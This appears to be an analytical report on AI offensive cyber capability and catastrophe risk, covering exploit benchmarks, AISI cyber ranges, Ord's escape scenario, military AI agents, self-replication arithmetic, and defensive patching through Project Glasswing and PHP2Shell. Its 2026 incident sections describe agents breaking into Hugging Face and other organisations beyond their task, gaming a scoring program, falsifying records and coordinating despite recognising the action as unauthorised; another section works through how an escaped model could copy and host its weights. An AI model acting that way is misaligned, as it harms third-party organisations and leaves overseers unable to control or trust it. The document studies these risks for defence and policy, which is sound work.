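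The second test, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours for each, with several protections turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), against 15 for Opus 4.6. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of those that can. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, but ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts, so these numbers deserve more trust than the company's internal ones. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

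In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severities for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

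Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that nobody had given it. In expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

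OpenAI ran these tests itself and has a commercial interest in looking advanced. But the designation delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, so it seems unlikely that publicity was the company's only motive.

### Carrying an intrusion through a network

The main public evidence on intrusions comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against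 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

These ranges were easy targets in important ways. The attacker started inside the network, the designers had planted a route for it to find, no one was defending the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

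AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range represents a firm doing confidential research, with separate corporate, management and research domains and many of the protections a careful company would use. It contains no planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

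On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy cyber range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. To solve the range, the models devised experiments, built their own tools and worked out new techniques, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

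AISI listed many caveats. Its staff had switched off the models' safeguards. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, so the result is evidence about how well they can spread inside a network but hardly any about whether they can get into one.

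The most important caveat is that the range had no security team, human or AI, only automatic protection on its machines. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given a good team time to notice something odd and disconnect the affected machines. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to fit into a single night.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That seems a fair reading.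 There has also been a real break-in that no test designer planned. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of exploit building.

### How fast these abilities grow and spread

AISI tracks progress with a set of smaller tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. For each model, it estimates the length of the longest task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

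The upward trend is clear enough, but the estimates of its rate are less exact than they look. AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the best models. AISI also limits how much text each model may process, which keeps the results comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could do. Still, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is removed from the calculation.

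The companies with the strongest models can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, alter them and run the model in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

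The gap may be wider for exploit building. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights were about to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still beat GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing. AISI warns that the past lag does not show whether open-weight models will make a jump like Mythos Preview's.

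Haigh nevertheless expects open-weight models about as capable as Astra in 2027. If he is right, the safeguards on the best closed models will have given defenders between a few months and a little over a year of extra time, and many of the devices Forescout studied will still be running the same software.

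## How break-ins could become a catastrophe

However widely these abilities spread, they would lead to a catastrophe only if two more premises hold. Premise 3 is that someone uses a model to attack a target, or that a model attacks one unprompted. Premise 4 is that the resulting break-ins add up to damage that people cannot repair, or cannot repair for a very long time.

### Ord's scenario in five steps

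Toby Ord, quoted in *Gaming the Future*, describes how an AI system might do this by itself. The system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers as backups in case someone deletes the original. It takes over millions more machines to form a botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one controller. It steals money from the owners' bank accounts and recruits people with blackmail, propaganda or pay. Ord thinks it would then be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate.

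| Step | What the AI system needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the internet | An open connection, or a flaw in the barrier around it | A sound barrier, or a monitor whose alarms people act on |
| Place copies elsewhere | Its own weights, machines with room for them, time to send them | Tight control of the weights, or someone who notices a huge transfer |
| Build a botnet | Exploits that work on many devices | Patches, differences between devices, police takedowns |
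| Obtain money | Bank logins, and a way to spend what it steals | Fraud checks and frozen accounts |
| Obtain human help | Secrets, persuasion or pay | People who refuse, report it or get caught |

Criminals already build botnets, empty bank accounts and pay accomplices, so the last three steps require no new abilities. Placing copies elsewhere matters most, because until a working copy exists on a machine outside the developer's control, the developer can stop the system by switching off its own servers. The system also wouldn't have to follow the steps in Ord's order. If it stole enough money, it could rent computers instead of building a botnet, and if it failed at one step, it could try again. Multiplying separate probabilities for the five steps would therefore understate the scenario's likelihood.

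This scenario is not yet a catastrophe, since the world has long lived with criminal underworlds. To cause a catastrophe, the system would have to do something criminals have never done, such as cutting off power in many countries at once, and then survive the response.

### Two routes that need no rogue AI

A state or a criminal group could direct AI agents at the same targets. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The state or group would need a model, a goal and a modest budget. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so ten thousand runs would cost about $1.7 million, although AISI's runs began with a foothold inside the network. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) collects reports from Microsoft, OpenAI and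 Google that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units were already using language models to translate stolen mail, map networks and write malware, though people still made the decisions.

This is the least speculative route to premise 3, because attackers already have a motive. But most of them want the world to keep working, which makes catastrophe less likely. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay, and it earns more by attacking them one at a time than by bringing everything down at once. A state depends on many of the same products as its enemies. Wartime is an exception, because a government may then want another country's services to collapse, though somebody can still order the attack to stop.

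That may not be true of the weapon that worries Dubber and Lazar, a military agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human direction. They argue that a state would build one because threatening another country's electricity, water and fuel is a strong means of coercion. The agent could also serve as a "dead hand", which retaliates even if an enemy has killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons might find this especially attractive. Such an agent would be built to target infrastructure and to keep working when nobody could reach it, which would also make it hard to recall. Rivalry would push states to deploy it before they had tested it properly, and it could escape during use or from the laboratory.

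In mid-2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent. They argued that AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent decides for itself how to achieve its sponsor's goal. They also argued that the main work left was to combine the tools.

Autonomous software may be too brittle to last long against people who are trying to confuse it, but Dubber and Lazar argue that networks are an unusually orderly environment because every message follows a published format. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading programs of a few hundred kilobytes that could not adapt at all and still did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. These examples show how far simple software can spread, but not that it could hold out for months against a determined clean-up. The damage was also far below the scale Dubber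 and Lazar have in mind, since they borrow a definition of catastrophe whose lower end is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

They also doubt that a treaty would prevent such weapons. An inspector would have to see the exploits, and an exploit loses its value once the other side knows about it.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The third route to premise 3 is overreach, in which a system goes beyond its task. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) stated that the evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratory experiments. By the following summer, AI agents had broken into at least four real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

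The largest case was the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of exploit building, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of computing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

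OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

Many of the agents had been stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, although early reports, such as one in Fortune (2026), said they were searching Hugging Face for answers. Many had already found an answer through a shortcut but expected the scoring program to reject it. The program did not make the check they expected, so the attack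 gained them nothing.

Most of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 already active on the message board joined in anyway. One stopped because nobody had authorised it to touch a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. It says that the first incident happened in April and that all three models mistook the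 systems for part of a simulation. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had led to these incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million such runs would produce more than 40 intrusions.

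AISI also reported that agents in its own cyber tests behaved in unsanctioned ways during runs with access to the live internet. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that this incident and another at the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, and that Astra took no part in that attack.

In September 2026, AISI published the result of a more controlled experiment, run entirely in simulation. AISI gave a pre-release version of Astra a task with defined targets and switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside the task by tampering with software that they would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. This difference is a reason to doubt that overreach will fade as models improve, though two models are too few to show a trend.

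### Overreach and lasting aims

These cases establish premise 3 in its weakest form. Some AI systems attack computers that nobody asked them to attack, while doing ordinary work for a reputable company.

The cases don't show that any of these systems has a lasting aim of its own, such as staying in operation or gaining power. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test. When Hugging Face revoked their access, several noted the error and decided to wait. Ord's system would be unlikely to do that. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Anthropic models were wrong about where they were, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they would do to a system they knew to be real.

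The cases do not rule such aims out either. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should answer this question and trace the behaviour to its origin in training. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading of the agents' records to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

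Some of what the agents did would be useful to a system with worse aims. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the rest. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records the investigators examined. All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring program. But anyone who relied on those records to supervise the agents would have been misled too.

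OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI had run the test without the protections it applies to its public products. It later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both figures come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitoring by studying this incident. A hundredfold reduction would also matter less if companies ran a hundred times as many agents.

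### Where an escaped model could run

To keep running after its developer decided to switch it off, an AI system would need other computers to run on. A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each would need 10^12 bytes of memory, or about 1 TB. If a home router has 128 MB, the model would fill 10^12 / (1.28 × 10^8), or about 7,800 routers, even if the routers' own software used no memory.

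Those routers could hold the model but would run it too slowly to be useful. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token passes through the model's layers in order. If every router held one slice and took 20 milliseconds to pass its result to the next, a single token would take 156 seconds and a thousand-token answer nearly two days. Routers working in parallel could shorten the wait, but they would have to exchange results constantly over home internet connections.

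Routers also go offline. If each one is available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 7,800 will be available together only 0.04% of the time. Storing every slice on two routers would make the whole model available about 99% of the time, but would require 15,600 routers. Dubber and Lazar expect a military agent to spread itself over many machines in this way. They acknowledge that delays and limited bandwidth would slow it down, but think a well-funded state could overcome these problems within a few years. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size would help, but it would still need nearly 2,000 routers.

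By contrast, a single server with eight large accelerators of 192 GB each has about 1.5 TB of memory, enough to hold the whole model, and its chips exchange data thousands of times faster than two homes can. For a system of this size, a data centre is therefore the more valuable target.

Small devices are still useful to the AI as relays that hide where commands come from, and as places to hide the small programs that would let it back in. At 128 MB each, the 369,000 devices that the FBI linked to SocksEscort would have had room for about 47 copies of the trillion-parameter model, but they were far more useful to criminals for disguising traffic. Dubber and Lazar describe a similar arrangement, in which an agent installs itself in full only where it finds enough computing power, such as an idle cluster of accelerators, and leaves a few kilobytes elsewhere.

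A copy that is not running needs only disk space, which many office computers have. Sending 1 TB at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Somebody might notice the transfer, but Dubber and Lazar list four breaches in which intruders removed hundreds of gigabytes without prompt detection. Ord's hidden backups are therefore plausible, although each would need a powerful server before it could run. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters at half a byte each takes up only 15 GB, which fits in a good gaming computer, but it would be much weaker than the best models.

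Accelerators are expensive, so their owners have more reason to watch them than a family has to watch its router. But the events at OpenAI are a reason not to rely on that monitoring. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the company did not understand the significance until July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

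### The evidence on self-replication

For an AI system that can administer servers, copying a model to another server is fairly routine. The hard part is getting the weights, unless the model is open-weight and the agent can download them. Dubber and Lazar cite Pan and colleagues (2024) for the possibility that an agent might replicate without being told to, as a means to some other goal.

The July attack is better evidence of how much current agents depend on their developer. The models kept running on OpenAI's servers and sent commands to the machines they had broken into. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The attack then faded, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues list many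 reasons that agents gave for joining the attack, but the list does not include copying their own weights to another machine.

In these incidents, agents spread through other people's networks, but no model set itself up to run on a hijacked machine, so Ord's second step remains a prediction. Open-weight models make that step easier, because a human attacker could install one on a hijacked server and tell it to make more copies.

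### From disruption to permanent loss

*Gaming the Future* cites estimates from the insurer Lloyd's that an attack on the US electricity grid could do up to $1 trillion of damage. That is roughly 3% of annual US output, a severe loss but one a rich country could absorb. According to the book, repairs would take months, arguably years, with entire states lacking power in the meantime. It also warns of mass starvation if a disaster reduced the number of people civilisation can support.

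The number of deaths would depend mostly on how long the power stayed off. Staff can restore software from a clean backup in hours or days, but a wrecked generator or large transformer has to be replaced with one built in a factory, which itself needs electricity. Poland's grid withstood the loss of remote control at 30 sites in the December 2025 attack, but that is weak evidence of how a grid would fare if an attack destroyed equipment in many places at once.

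Defenders can recover only if they clean hijacked devices faster than the attack takes over more. Suppose each hijacked device would take over *b* others a day if every device were vulnerable, but only a share *s* of devices is vulnerable. If defenders clean a share *c* of the hijacked devices each day, the number of hijacked devices grows when *bs* is greater than *c* and shrinks when *bs* is less than *c*. For example, if *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the number shrinks once fewer than 40% of devices are vulnerable.

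The calculation leaves out much of what an intelligent attacker could do. It could find new flaws, which would raise *s* again, or disable the telephones and update servers defenders rely on, which would lower *c*. A few hidden copies could also restart the attack after it seemed to be over. Dubber and Lazar fear that completely removing such an agent might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They recommend fallbacks that an intruder cannot reach, including local manual controls, paper copies of critical records and hand-operated signalling systems.

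Defenders can also disconnect systems. Hugging Face had revoked the agents' credentials before it knew whose they were. According to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Disconnecting one company causes little disruption, but cutting off whole countries would cause some of the damage the attacker intended. The offices that took their websites down over the flaws in PHP experienced this on a small scale.

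A severe blackout is different from permanent loss of control, in which people could no longer stop or correct AI systems. An AI system that destroyed the grid would soon lose its own power, because data centres' backup generators need fuel deliveries. It would also need people to replace its chips. If it aimed to survive, it would have good reason to keep the grid running and stay unnoticed while it gained money, computing power and human allies. Human attackers in a war, or a military AI agent ordered to destroy, would not have this constraint. The worst disruption therefore seems more likely to come from people and their weapons, while permanent loss of control would more likely begin with a long, quiet intrusion. Insecure devices make both easier, but a quiet takeover would also require an AI system with lasting aims, and the incidents of 2026 provide no clear evidence of one.

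### Whether the threshold is already behind us

*Gaming the Future* defines the "AI Threshold" as the point at which AI becomes powerful enough to destroy civilisation, and claims that the world has already passed it. A coordinated attack would have to exploit many different flaws in many different systems, and the book cites DARPA's first contest as proof that a shortage of skilled people no longer prevents such an attack.

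The authors explain why civilisation has survived by returning to their 2017 point that the strongest states hold back, and add that these states mostly use their exploits for spying. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 fits this explanation. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence got into several federal departments through widely used network software and used their access mainly to collect information.

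The book was early about the shortage of skilled people, but AI systems have since greatly reduced it. Its larger claim does not follow from that, because an attacker who can break into thousands of systems must still work out how to do lasting physical damage through them, do it in enough places at once, and keep doing it while people repair what they can. No contest or cyber range has tested any of these steps.

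Civilisation's survival so far is weak evidence on either side. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe had been the same every year since the 2016 contest, and call it *p*. The probability of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 26%. Ten such years therefore count strongly against a yearly risk of one in three, but are compatible with one in twenty. But the risk has not been constant. Models that build exploits as well as Mythos Preview have existed only since April 2026, and eight months is too short to learn much from. If the restraint of a few capable states has prevented a catastrophe, it will offer less protection once people with much less to lose can download models with the same abilities.

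## Finding and patching flaws as a defence

An AI system that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that wrote the software, and many people in the industry expect the companies to gain more from this than attackers. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, told Reuters that he expected a couple of years of weekly alarms but a good result in the end, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) describes the company's hope that defenders will gain a permanent advantage.

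### Why defenders might win, and why they might not

A program has a finite number of flaws. Its owner can look for them before release and has the source code, which made inspection about six times cheaper in Forescout's study. Each repair is also permanent, because later copies will not contain the flaw. Attackers with equally good tools should therefore find less and less to exploit.

One trouble with this argument is that programs keep changing. Suppose a company's programmers add 10 flaws a month, and its searches remove 20% of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 50, because 20% of 50 is 10. If better tools raise the removal rate to 40%, the total falls to 25. But if AI also helps the programmers write twice as much code, and flaws are just as common in it, the total returns to 50.

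The company also has to get each patch onto every device that runs the program, and publishing the patch shows attackers where to look. They can compare the old and new versions, and the few lines that differ often reveal the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a public change labelled as a fix for the login page gives the flaw away even if the programmers haven't announced it.

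*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, the extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified calculation illustrates why. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs everything it finds before the attacker can strike. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]^20. When *p* is 1%, neither side finds much, and the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. At 50%, the attacker almost always succeeds. At 99%, its chance falls back to 18%, and at 99.9% it is only 2%.

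Forescout's system found 40% of the known flaws in its benchmark, which would put it close to the worst point for defenders. The calculation is too pessimistic in treating the two searches as independent. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will find many of the same flaws, and a defender who searches first will remove much of what the attacker would have found. But the calculation is also far too optimistic, because it assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, immediately and on every affected device.

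### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence of how long repair takes. The company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, and they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

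| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the programs' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of the flaws they checked were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Reviewers had agreed with the model's severity ratings more often in the earlier sample of 198 reports. Even so, if the 62.4% rate holds for the rest, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

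Much of the delay came before maintainers heard about the flaws. Six outside firms did most of the checking, and by 22 May they and Anthropic had checked 28% of the serious candidates. For each one, somebody has to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check that no fix already exists and write a detailed report. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Some maintainers asked to receive reports without waiting for anyone to check them, and the 530 include about 175 of these unchecked reports.

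Next, the maintainers have to write a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many of them are volunteers who also have to deal with a flood of worthless AI-generated reports from other people. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down. Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches, though that figure somewhat overstates the problem. By convention, finders keep a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, and most of these reports were still within the 90 days. Anthropic also expects that it missed some patches released without an announcement.

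Companies that repair their own code went much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a weaker model. Repair speed therefore seems to depend more on whether somebody is paid to fix the flaws than on how difficult they are. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join, including operators in power, water and healthcare, and planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to repairing them. It did not give a new count of repairs in the June announcement.

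### Patches written by AI

If there are too few people to write patches, AI could write them too. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems patched nearly four of every five flaws they found. That rate is encouraging, but the flaws had been planted for the competition.

Neither of Anthropic's Glasswing posts gives an error rate for AI-written patches, and the number of patches that customers accept does not measure how many work. A bad patch can be hard to recognise. On the home router with the unchecked 64-byte slot, for example, one patch could reject long names on the settings page but leave the same copying routine open to attack from another page. Another could count characters wrongly and lock out owners whose names contain accented letters. Both patches would pass a test that sends the original 200-byte name.

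Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 patches, 800 are correct, and testing catches nine out of ten of the faulty ones. The maker then releases 820 patches, of which 20 are faulty. That may be acceptable for a website. A hospital that has once lost a system to a bad update will probably spend longer testing the next one, and its devices will stay vulnerable in the meantime. AI can also help with testing. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Google's security firm Wiz used AI to test the patches for the PHP flaws of October 2026. Those flaws also involved a delay that writing patches faster would not have prevented.

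### PHP2Shell

PHP runs about 70% of websites whose programming language is known. The foundation that funds its development has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

In 2024, a contractor fixing problems found by an outside audit noticed signs of trouble in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody had a concrete way to exploit it, so other repairs came first. The developers discussed several solutions, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing others to rewrite their extensions. The work stalled while they tried to reach consensus, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). The foundation later called this a "structural failure".

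AI then supplied the missing exploit. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP's code on 30 July 2026, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol and funding from OpenAI. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server through the problem that the contractor had noticed, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. Wiz reported another route on 24 August. Since three teams with similar tools reached the same flaw within two weeks, a fourth may also have found it and told nobody.

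The audit led to the discovery of two vulnerabilities, together known as PHP2Shell, both of which are memory errors. The first involves the limit PHP sets on how much memory each web request may use. When a request exceeds the limit, PHP stops what it is doing and runs its clean-up code. If PHP was halfway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats that data as complete. An attacker who makes a request fail at exactly the right moment can use this error to run commands on the server. The second arises because PHP can keep using a reference to memory it has already released, so a later request acts on whatever that memory now contains. The PHP project warned in its *News Archive* (2026) that every installation answering web requests was at risk, and that an attacker needed no password.

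The repair took from 11 August to late October, although the developers had made it their top priority. Since July they had also published 15 vulnerabilities and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. They gave the patches privately to the companies that package PHP for others, so that everyone could release them together at 14:00 UTC on 22 October.

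The flaws stayed secret until about 15:00 on 20 October, when their identifiers began to circulate on forums, along with a false severity score. One of the posters, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The PHP developers brought the release forward by a day. About half an hour after they announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it took the video down.

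At 07:41 on 21 October, Chainguard, which distributes ready-built software, released versions containing the fix more than six hours early. Attackers could then try to work out the flaws from the repaired program before most people could install the fix. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the foundation accused Chainguard of ignoring weeks of coordination. Chainguard's chief executive replied that he had consulted several researchers and had made the fix available to everyone, including non-customers.

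Chainguard probably did not start the rush. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* dates the first scan by a tool named after the flaws to 03:59 that morning, nearly four hours before Chainguard's release. By the time the official patches came out, such tools had run from more than 100 internet addresses. Many of the tools were harmless, and about a third of the traffic Fastly recorded through the next day was labelled by its senders as defensive testing.

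The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or disconnect their servers. French local government sites, including one for the Paris police, went offline, as did the Dutch national identity service DigiD and the Dutch House of Representatives' website, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws, as ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* notes.

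### How much damage followed

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October, before any public leak. Amazon does not know how that person learned of them.

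For the first few days, nobody could confirm that an attack had worked. The foundation's director said on 21 October that the exploits in circulation were incomplete or broken. But a team at the security start-up Tolmo used AI to build a working exploit in under 24 hours, and a researcher there estimated that the same work would once have taken several weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*.

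On 24 October, Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity saw attackers take control of his decoy servers. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* describes how they made PHP run out of memory, read about 800 kilobytes of its internal data, used that data to locate a function and then sent a second request that ran a command. They succeeded 35 times on three servers. Karimi had set up the decoys to make the attack easy, so this showed that the method worked but not that it would work on ordinary websites. On 26 October, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

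Evidence of real victims was mixed. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim on 25 October because it could not confirm how the intruders got in, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another firm, Dream, then reported that Chinese hackers had broken into 25 servers, some belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the hackers targeted Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. They combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, and went from first connection to lasting control in under 15 minutes.

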